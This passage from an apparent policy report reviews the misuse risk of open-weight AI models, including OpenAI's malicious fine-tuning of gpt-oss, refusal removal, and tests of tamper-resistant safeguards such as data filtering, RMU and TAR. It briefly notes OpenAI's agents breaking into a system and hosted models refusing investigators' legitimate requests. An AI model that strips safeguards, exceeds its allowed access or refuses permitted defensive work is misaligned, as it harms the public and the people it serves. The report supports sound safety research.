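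The finding on security flaws dates from February 2024 and rests on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Models have since become far better at this work. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could write the same exploit demonstration that led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5. An analyst would have to repeat the six steps before calling the marginal risk low today.

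The framework also calls for comparing open models with hosted services as they actually work, because hosted services' filters sometimes fail. The paper acknowledges other limits in its method, which doesn't weigh risks against benefits and covers only dangers already identified.

If developers compare each release only with earlier releases, the total risk can climb in small steps. In the invented example, ten developers might publish models one after another, each raising the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point. Each release would then add 0.02 successes a year. If the limit for a single release is 0.05, all ten would pass, but together they would raise the chance from 0.5% to 1.5% and triple the number of successes.

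One remedy is to measure every release against a fixed starting point, such as the world before any capable open-weight model. But the tenth developer can fairly object that holding back its model would prevent only 0.02 successes, since the other nine are already out. That smaller figure is right for the developer's own decision, but a government deciding on a rule for all ten needs the total. Before it published gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI made the narrower comparison, with existing open-weight models. Even for a single developer, the narrower figure can be too low, because each release also makes the next one easier to justify.

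### Would terrorists bother?

Byman and Subrahmanian describe terrorist groups as technologically conservative. A group can lose members, money and secrecy in a failed experiment, so most stay with methods they trust. According to CSIS, guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) accept that AI can make some terrorist activities more efficient, but find limited evidence that it significantly improves the ability to carry out attacks. They regard many of the predicted threats as hypothetical.

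Islamic State supporters have so far published little about AI that is alarming. In June 2025 the editors of a magazine run by the group's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan declared the use of AI a personal religious duty, then retracted the claim. Broekaert and Clarke found the magazine's advice shallow, such as a suggestion to ask a chatbot for business ideas like a modest fashion label. They also found supporters discussing explosives and drones with more serious intent, but could not tell whether those supporters had got anything that worked from a model.

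Sceptics add that the information is already public. This is largely true of individual facts, but an attacker also has to find them, judge which are reliable and put them in order. Brobst imagines militants who capture a Russian machine gun that none of them can operate. The manual is online, but in Russian, and a model could translate it for them within minutes. But models can give wrong answers in a confident tone, and the people who most need the help are the least able to notice the errors.

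The usual reply to the sceptics is that small open-weight models fit their own account of what terrorists like. Broekaert and Clarke cite the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin, who found that violent extremists tend to adopt technologies that are cheap, portable, and easy to obtain, use and conceal. A small open-weight model is free, fits on a memory stick and runs offline, where no company sees what its users ask. One participant in an Islamic State chat forum recommended local models for this reason, writing that hosted companies "may report you to the feds". Such a model also eases an old problem for terrorist groups, which need to communicate to plan but expose themselves to the police whenever they do.

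This reply is more persuasive about the tool than about the weapon. A private chatbot is simple to use, but a biological weapon is still difficult to make. A group that prefers simple methods will therefore probably use the chatbot to improve its propaganda, fraud or bombings. Brobst expects this and thinks AI companies give it too little attention. Small improvements to many ordinary attacks could kill more people than one failed attempt at a spectacular attack.

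Past terrorist attacks are also a weaker guide to future ones than they seem. The 80% figure reflects what attackers did when the alternatives were hard, so it doesn't show whether they preferred their methods or couldn't manage others. Analysts once dismissed the danger of terrorist drones because they pictured groups trying to copy large American military aircraft, but the Islamic State adapted small commercial drones. The habits of established groups are little help in predicting what a lone attacker will do.

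### The defenders' case

Supporters of open release argue that it also strengthens the people who prevent attacks. They made this case to the US government in July 2026 in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on Microsoft's website. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the release of Kimi K3 prompted the letter, while the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reports that the letter had 77 signatories when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later. By August 3, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

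The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and that a developer cannot control or easily trace copies after release. They still oppose a ban. They argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect and rehearse attacks. Outside researchers can examine open models and find faults that the developer of a closed model might miss or conceal. Relying on a few closed models would also leave many organisations exposed to the same failure.

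Hugging Face, which signed the letter, had recently used open-weight models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents because hosted models refused to help. An investigator may have to show a model the intruder's code and ask what it does, and a safety filter can easily mistake that request for an attacker's. The case also supports the signatories' claim that closed models are not inherently safe, since the intruding agents belonged to a developer of closed models.

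Defenders may not need published weights, because a developer could verify a company under attack and relax the filters for it, much as Anthropic gave selected security partners access to Mythos 5. But an organisation can't wait for approval during an intrusion, and many small ones would never get it. A model already on their own machines is available immediately and lets them keep confidential evidence in-house.

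In the invented example, suppose that the older downloadable model gives attackers a 1.4% chance of success and the new one 1.5%, but that defenders also use the new model and stop a fifth of the attacks that would have succeeded. The chance then falls to 1.2%, and the number of successes a year falls from 0.28 before the release to 0.24. But if the new model is barely better than the old one for attackers, it is probably barely better for defenders too, and they could have stopped many of the same attacks with the old one.

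Amodei doubts that greater access will favour defenders in every field. In the reply Anthropic published on July 27, he wrote that biology may give attackers a strong advantage because a sufficiently capable model might help them turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to accelerate Covid-19 vaccines. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw and send the update to its customers within days, but vaccinating a population takes much longer. He acknowledged that this was a worry, not an established fact, and wanted rigorous tests before release to settle it.

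Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever called for a ban on open-weight models and described those without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* quotes his argument that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop misuse "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He favoured mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wanted to limit authoritarian countries' access to powerful chips and stop industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

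Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses business when customers switch to free ones. It was the only leading AI laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), although Google and OpenAI, which signed, depend on the same business model. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models, and many other signatories host such models or build products on them. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they aren't evidence about whether attackers have an advantage over defenders in biology.

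Despite their public quarrel, Amodei and the signatories both reject a general ban and accept testing. They disagree about when to act. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which would spare developers from restrictions based on dangers that may never appear. Amodei wants testing before release. Timing matters most for published weights, because the copies that caused harm cannot be recalled once the harm is proven.

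## Experiments in which developers trained models toward harm

Pre-release tests usually cover the version of a model that the developer is about to publish, with its safety training intact. Someone who downloads the model can remove that training, connect the model to the web and train it further in a dangerous subject. In a malicious fine-tuning test, the developer does the same before release and measures how capable the resulting model is. OpenAI published the results of such a test in August 2025 alongside its open-weight gpt-oss models.

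### What a test of the released model misses

The reports on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 used the rate at which the models refused unsafe requests to estimate possible harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's account of its gpt-oss test, calls this method useful but flawed. Refusal rates help predict what an ordinary user will get, but a determined attacker will modify the model.

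Refusals also hide ability. If a test counts a refusal as a wrong answer, then

score = share of questions answered × share of those answers that are right

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model answers only 10 of 100 dangerous questions and gets 6 right, for a score of 6%. If someone removes the refusals and the model is equally accurate on the other 90, it scores 60% without having learned anything. If further training in the subject then raises the score to 65%, removing the refusals accounts for 54 points of the total gain and increased ability for the other 5.

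In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary tests reveal only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour. They work for Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models. They want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of it. Malicious fine-tuning comes closer to that maximum but can't establish it, because one team's failure to train a dangerous skill into a model doesn't show that every team would fail.

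### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI released two models, with about 117 billion and 21 billion weights, and ran the test on the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. The company imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a large computing budget, such as seven figures in dollars. The original training of gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Even so, Wallace and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch.

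OpenAI deliberately simulated a strong attacker by having its own researchers try to make the model dangerous using the company's best training methods. Few of the lone individuals and terrorist groups of concern have such resources. If OpenAI's researchers could not make the model dangerous enough to worry about, a weaker attacker probably couldn't either.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). The researchers trained one version of gpt-oss for biology and another for cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement because they thought the model was far from the danger level and unlikely to reach it with a little more training.

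The researchers trained both versions with reinforcement learning. The biology version practised answering specialist questions while searching the web. The cybersecurity version practised on capture-the-flag challenges, contest puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers also made a third version trained only to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. Comparing it with the other two helps to separate the effect of being willing to answer from the effect of being more capable.

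They compared the results with those of o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent an attacker who gets round a hosted model's safeguards. They did not maliciously fine-tune the three open-weight models.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the technical description published with the models, uses these results to assess whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether its release would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

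Whether a model reaches the High threshold is a separate question from how much it adds to the models people can already download. The best open-weight model in biology might still fall short of High, and a model that reaches High might add almost nothing because another downloadable model had already reached it.

### Results in biology

Four of the tests show gpt-oss's strengths and weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues report the comparisons in the last two columns.

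| Test | What it measures | Score of human experts | gpt-oss after training, against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Knowledge about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions that are hard to answer without experience or contacts in the field | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
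| ProtocolQA | Finding the error in a published laboratory procedure | Median 42%; stronger baseline 54% | Below both | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding the error in an unpublished procedure | 36.4% at the 80th percentile | Below | Lower | Significantly higher |

Some of the researchers' 95% confidence intervals are several percentage points wide, so a one-point lead over o3 means little. The study used a near-final version of gpt-oss. In the model card's results for the released version, o3 is ahead on tacit knowledge too.

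SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web access. SecureBio also had people probe the model by hand and set it longer tasks. In this broader assessment, SecureBio rated gpt-oss below o3 in reliability and depth.

Willingness to answer made the biggest difference on the long-form questions. The released model scored about zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model did better than the experts. The version trained only to comply could already discuss every stage the questions covered, so much of the knowledge must have been there before the biology training. On the other tests, the released model seldom refused because the questions look like ordinary laboratory problems, so any gains there had to come from better answers.

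Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the overall gain in biology to removing the model's refusals and letting it browse the web. The specialist training apparently contributed less. They aimed some of it at finding errors in laboratory procedures, where early results were furthest from expert level, but the model still fell short of the experts. An attacker with much less money could probably get a good part of the improvement, because removing refusals is cheap and the released gpt-oss can already browse.

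### Results in cybersecurity

The cybersecurity version improved slightly on professional-level contest puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error. According to the model card, it scored 3 percentage points below o3. Making the model more willing to comply did not improve its results, because the released model had never refused in these tests.

OpenAI counted a puzzle as solved if the model succeeded at least once in twelve attempts. With a chance of success *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a p of 5%, an invented figure, twelve attempts would give 46%. But a model that fails once often repeats its mistake. Wallace and colleagues therefore used

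chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where α allows for the similarity between attempts. If α were 0.5, the twelve attempts would give only about 16%. They fitted the formula to their own results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to reach a 75% chance of success on the professional set. An attacker could afford this when searching for flaws in a copy of a program at home. On a hospital's live network, hundreds of failed attempts would be likely to attract attention.

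The company also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. No model completed any of them unaided. The study and the model card differ on whether hints helped.

The model failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early, rather than because it lacked knowledge of hacking. Cybersecurity training did little to fix these problems, which didn't surprise Wallace and colleagues, since gpt-oss had already been trained extensively on long tasks. The result may soon be out of date, because developers are working hard to make every new model better at such tasks.

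### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after malicious fine-tuning. The comparison with o3 supported this conclusion because OpenAI had already rated o3 below High.

OpenAI also concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models, though it might add a little. On most tests, at least one rival open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The researchers had not given the rivals the same training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. This strengthens the conclusion about gpt-oss, but it also means the study did not establish how dangerous the rivals could become.

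OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. While the tests were under way, other developers released Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which were competitive with it. A few weeks earlier, the same model would have looked like more of an advance. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider a model's overall risk as well as how it compares with existing models, since small advances add up.

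### The outside reviewers

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models) and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. The reviewers saw a draft of the study, descriptions of the training data and preliminary results from fine-tuning a hosted model, o4-mini, and could question the study's researchers. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

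OpenAI changed the experiment on their advice. It added training in finding laboratory errors and created TroubleshootingBench, whose procedures are not available online. It also reported how often the model refused before and after training, so that readers could distinguish refusal from inability. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models' performance, according to METR (2025), so OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models. The correction mattered because ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline.

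METR counted eight of its 17 recommendations as implemented and one as partly addressed. In the partly addressed one, METR had asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" and later that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance. It did not share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from the threshold for High.

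In the review, OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account of the review before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the published study and an earlier draft, but METR says its conclusions stayed the same.

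OpenAI was evaluating its own product and had a commercial interest in releasing it. But it disclosed much more than a statement that the model was safe, and other researchers can repeat some of the tests on the public weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, months after people began downloading the model.

### Limits of the gpt-oss result

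The test covered only biology and cybersecurity, not other harms such as fraud, terrorist propaganda or help with planning a shooting. OpenAI groups chemical weapons with biological ones, but the tests reported in that category were about biology.

OpenAI defines its High capability level in biology by how much a model helps novices, but none of the tests had novices attempt a task. They measured whether a model could answer questions, most of them harmless in themselves. A model could do well on these and still be of little use to someone who can't do the laboratory work, and one that scores below experts could help someone who knows far less than they do.

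The study could also have underestimated what an attacker might achieve in 2025. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets with gaps in the skills they covered, and gave the model simple tools. They did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, though they suggest that doing so might have brought further gains.

The weights of gpt-oss will stay as they were in August 2025, but someone who downloads them in 2028 can use the training methods, software and helper models of 2028. However, attackers by then will probably prefer a newer and more capable open-weight model, so the danger from gpt-oss itself may not grow much.

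METR describes another route to misuse. A biology company might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the new weights, and a misuser could start from those. OpenAI's study left this out and considered only attackers with fewer resources than such a company. Tse and colleagues similarly point out that once a skilled team has removed a model's safeguards and published the result, ordinary users can download it. A typical criminal may therefore use a model that he lacked the resources to produce himself.

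The comparison with o3 was already dated when gpt-oss came out, because OpenAI was by then treating a newer hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The finding about gpt-oss still holds, since it required only a reference model below the High threshold. But it doesn't extend to later open-weight models that outperform o3, and their developers would have to run the test again. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

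### Other developers and institutes

Wallace and colleagues cite Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as major releases that relied on tests of the published version. A developer may run a malicious fine-tuning test and keep the results private, so the lack of a published test doesn't prove that none took place.

Tse and colleagues write that tests under adversarial fine-tuning should be "a necessary step for open-weight release". The recommendation has some credibility because Z.AI publishes the weights of its own models. They also recommend that developers test again after any material change to a model's training or tools, but they accept simpler checks for models well below the frontier. The developer of a small translation model, for example, would have little reason to spend millions on testing how a terrorist might fine-tune it.

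Z.AI reportedly released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners examined the model in controlled settings, then more people gained access through a hosted service, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The description of this process doesn't specify whether those evaluations included malicious fine-tuning. A trial on a hosted service can show only how people use the original model, not how they could modify it once they have the weights.

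Independent institutes have published related experiments. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the molecular biologist Steph Guerra, summarises a study in which her team at the American research organisation tested several open-weight models. The team could remove the models' safeguards easily and cheaply, and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (October 2026) found that filtering the training data of protein models limited dangerous abilities, but that this protection did not necessarily withstand fine-tuning.

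Guerra's summary describes how her team removed refusals from models that were already capable. OpenAI's study also tried to teach gpt-oss more about biology and hacking, which requires money and specialists that many outside testers lack. But if most of the gain comes from removing refusals and adding web access, as it did for gpt-oss in biology, the cheaper test will often reveal much of what matters. Guerra calls such tests "snapshots" because an attacker would still have to obtain materials, then make, test and release the biological agent, and nobody can safely test that whole sequence.

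## Experiments with safeguards meant to survive download

A downloaded model comes without the developer's filters and account checks, but every copy includes whatever is built into the weights. Several research groups have therefore tried to build safeguards into the weights. Ordinary safety training is in the weights too, but *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI, found that it did not survive further training by others in any of the 21 open-weight models tested.

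Casper and colleagues accept that enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard. Developers can only hope to make undoing them too expensive or difficult for most people who would misuse the model. They can leave dangerous material out of the original training data, remove knowledge from a finished model, or train the model so that later retraining has less effect.

### Leaving dangerous material out

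The main experiment on filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For all but one of the models, they first removed documents on subjects such as the genetic modification of viruses and the history of bioterrorism. The removed material was mostly harmless in itself and stood in for information that would be too dangerous to use in research.

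The filter first looked for terms common in dangerous documents, such as "pathogen". The stricter version removed every document with at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in a shorter final part. This also removed a lot of harmless biology material. In the milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final part and removed only those it rated as dangerous, or 4.96%. The classifier added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

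O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about the missing subjects. A model could score 46% on the original set by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also added a harder format in which the model rates each answer separately, and there the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no noticeable loss on tests of other knowledge, common sense and reading, but they warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests don't detect.

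The researchers also tried to teach the filtered models the biology they had missed. The protection held for up to 10,000 steps of retraining (a step is one update of the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as defences added after training could withstand. Retraining on unrelated encyclopaedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, so a law firm that fine-tunes such a model to draft leases would not weaken the safeguard by accident.

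Each 10,000-step run took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They think good training material would be the greater obstacle. The research dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous equivalent would require rarer expertise. But nobody has measured how good the material has to be.

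### When the user supplies the missing information

Filtering training data keeps facts out of a model, but the model can still use those facts when a prompt supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Someone intent on misuse could supply passages from a textbook in the same way, or connect the model to web search, which accounted for much of the improvement in OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss.

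The researchers reply that the model adds little for a person who can find the information through a search tool. This is only partly convincing, because finding a paper is easier than understanding it, and a model can explain it to someone who couldn't follow it alone. On the other hand, Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search the web better than non-experts, and the same may be true of models. A model with no background in virology might choose poor sources or miss a contradiction between them. They knew of no direct test of this in large models, so it is unclear how much of the protection remains once a filtered model has web access.

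O'Brien and colleagues had more success when they added circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text. Models with this defence failed the questions even when given the answer. But retraining quickly removed the defence, and no model in the study withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the information.

To fill the gap with false information, they also trained models on biology texts that another AI model had rewritten to contain errors. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and further training on these texts often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong texts made the models more familiar with the subject, which helped them guess.

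### Changing a finished model

Filtering has to happen before training, and a developer who later discovers a gap in the filter may have to start again. Knowledge removal, which researchers call "unlearning", works on a finished model and costs far less. A leading method, RMU, relies on the long lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a text. Write h(x) for the numbers that text x produces in the model being changed, and h₀(x) for those it produced in the original. The method lowers

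L = ‖h(dangerous text) − c·u‖² + α‖h(harmless text) − h₀(harmless text)‖²

where u is a fixed random direction and c and α are constants. Lowering the part before the plus sign makes the model process dangerous text as if it were noise. Lowering the rest keeps its handling of harmless text as it was.

Tamper-resistant training goes further by preparing the model for an attack. The best-known method is TAR, which *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced. During training, a program repeatedly simulates an attempt to retrain the model, measures how much of the unwanted ability returns, and adjusts the weights so that the attempt would achieve less. As in RMU, another part of the calculation protects general ability. The paper reported these scores for biosecurity:

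| Defence | General knowledge | Dangerous knowledge before retraining | Dangerous knowledge after retraining (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

RMU brings the model's score on dangerous knowledge close to chance and lowers its general knowledge score by only 1.5 points. But retraining restores 33.7 of the 39.3 points RMU removed from the dangerous-knowledge score, or 86%. With TAR, retraining restores only 7.1 of 42.4 points, or 17%, but TAR lowers the general knowledge score by 12.6 points, about 30% of the undefended model's margin above chance.

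According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences often report that a model withstands retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but the best defences of the same kinds last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison partly because two earlier studies had found that it resisted retraining poorly and made models less fluent.

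Hossain and colleagues re-tested TAR and six other defences on three models with about 8 billion weights each. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how willing, specific and convincing they were. After malicious retraining, an undefended Llama model averaged 0.85 and the same model with TAR averaged 0.79. TAR made no difference on the other two models. A version published by TAR's developers did somewhat better in the worst case, but it scored 0.18 on a demanding general test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and part came from answers in the wrong format.

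None of the seven defences withstood the full set of attacks. Two ruined the Llama models' general ability without preventing harmful answers. Several had been designed to resist weaker attacks, and a carefully tuned defence called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately mild one. Such a defence might help a company whose training data contains a few bad examples, but it would not stop someone determined to misuse the model.

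These re-tests measured whether models refuse, so they don't count against filtering, which removes knowledge rather than willingness to answer. This difference probably explains why filtering lasts longer. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves them intact. Retraining then only has to break the wrapper, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject.

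### Why facts are easier to filter than skills

Filtering suits precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. A model is unlikely to work out the results of a particular virology experiment from unrelated text such as novels. Abusive language, by contrast, requires no special information. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data with toxic text filtered out, and found that these models did not consistently withstand retraining better than unfiltered ones. Some earlier studies found that models trained with less toxic text were easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can suppress knowledge but not a general tendency such as rudeness or a readiness to comply.

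Programming is even harder to filter, because the harmful and useful abilities are largely the same. A hospital's security staff and an extortionist targeting the hospital both need a model that can read code, find a flaw and show that it is real. Developers could remove manuals written for criminals, but the model would still learn about flaws from ordinary textbooks, bug reports and corrected code. Removing those too would make it worse at programming and at defending systems. The model could also regain some of the skill through practice, since a program can score its attempts automatically. Casper and colleagues list how to separate offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question.

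Even in science, it is hard to decide what to filter out of training data. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering out a whole field gives more lasting protection than filtering out a niche topic. But it also removes more useful material, some of which a vaccine researcher may need. Models can also sometimes infer general knowledge from scattered hints in their training data, so a filter that catches every dangerous document might still leave enough for a model to reach some of the same conclusions.

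Developers can reduce this drawback by storing the sensitive knowledge separately. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) worked with Anthropic on a model that has a small extra group of weights for each sensitive field. During training, text about virology mainly changes the virology group, which the developer can delete afterwards. In principle, the developer could publish the model without that group and offer the complete version to vetted laboratories through a hosted service.

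The researchers tried this on a model with 800 million weights and four fields: virology, nuclear physics, cybersecurity and specialised code. Deleting a group removed nearly as much as filtering would have, and the loss held up well under retraining. A model treated with an ordinary unlearning method recovered almost completely. Two of the four fields involve computing, which is encouraging, but the researchers measured how well the model predicted text in each field, not whether it could break into a network. Anthropic had not used the method in its products when the study appeared in July 2026.

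### Do the results hold for larger models?

A model with 6.9 billion weights is small in 2026, when developers publish models more than a hundred times that size. Training a large model twice, with and without a filter, is expensive, so researchers mostly train a series of small ones and look for a trend.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers filtered medical content out of the training data as a stand-in for dangerous material. They tested removing individual words and phrases as well as whole documents. Filtering words and phrases can drop a sentence about salmonella from an article on farming and keep the rest.

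Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. The largest model trained with medical words removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The models filtered word by word scored around chance on two medical examinations, slightly worse in biology, and no worse in unrelated subjects. They were also easier to train to refuse medical questions, which suggests that a model can learn to decline questions on a subject it knows little about.

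The results on retraining were less impressive. Raising the largest model's medical ability to that of an unfiltered one took 13 times as much text after word-by-word removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after whole-document removal. O'Brien and colleagues, who also filtered whole documents, found an advantage of more than ten times over other defences. The studies used different measures and compared filtering with different methods, so the true size of the advantage is uncertain. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less retraining relative to their original training, whichever defence they had.

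Roland and colleagues tested models with up to 5 billion weights and found a more favourable trend. Compared with unfiltered models of the same size, larger filtered models lost more of their virology ability and regained less of it under retraining. But in absolute terms, they were still better at virology than smaller filtered models. The absolute level matters more for misuse, because an attacker cares how good the help is, not how much better an unfiltered version would have been.

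Larger models may also need cleaner filtering. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) that labelling large amounts of harmful text is expensive, and that larger models learn more from each example, so a small amount of mislabelled text could give them a dangerous ability. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents. Separate groups of weights may help when labelling is imperfect. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their data, their method removed considerably more of the unwanted ability than filtering did.

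OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is probably the largest filtered model with published retraining tests, and experts interpret the results differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites it as an example of a major developer adopting filtering and notes that the retrained versions stayed below OpenAI's danger threshold. Casper and colleagues cite the same study as a case in which filtering proved ineffective. Both could be right, since the model may have stayed below the threshold for reasons unrelated to the filter. Outsiders can't tell whether the filter made a difference, because they don't have an unfiltered version of the model to compare it with and don't know how much text OpenAI removed.

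Larger size does not seem to protect a model's ordinary safety training from being undone by retraining. In preliminary tests by Hossain and colleagues, a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached a harmfulness score of 0.93 after retraining, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the smaller version.

### What a convincing test would need

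Casper and colleagues set out 16 open technical problems, several of which concern testing. The gap between developers' claims and outside results suggests that people with no stake in a defence should try to break it. They also need to try many kinds of attack, because a defence that withstands one may fail against a slight variation. Most published tests cover only fine-tuning, although other changes to a model can also weaken its safeguards.

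Researchers also have to check that the attacked model is still useful. Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its general score. When they dropped this condition, one Qwen model became very compliant, but its general score fell from 59% to 18%, so it would be little help with the tasks it agreed to do. The same check also identifies defences that look safe only because they have damaged the model.

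Researchers report resistance in training steps, tokens, computation or effort, which makes their results hard to compare. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The cost of the whole attack, including expertise and training material, would be more informative. That cost also depends on the model. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest models require substantial hardware and skill to retrain.

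For filtered models, the test should include web access and realistic tasks, and compare the model with one trained on the subject and given the same tools. Few developers publish a test close to this. When Casper and colleagues published their list in March 2026, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported a malicious fine-tuning test before release. They warn that without common tests, developers may be tempted to add superficial safeguards that do well in an evaluation but fail soon after download.

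## Tests of what released models can do and agree to do

Retraining defeats most safeguards built into a model's weights, so the danger from an open-weight model depends mainly on its abilities. Whether it refuses harmful requests also matters, because many people will use it as downloaded. In 2026 government institutes, security companies and a counter-terrorism organisation tested both abilities and refusals. They learned most about hacking, where tests can be run without hurting anyone and a computer can check whether an attack worked.

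### Hacking tasks

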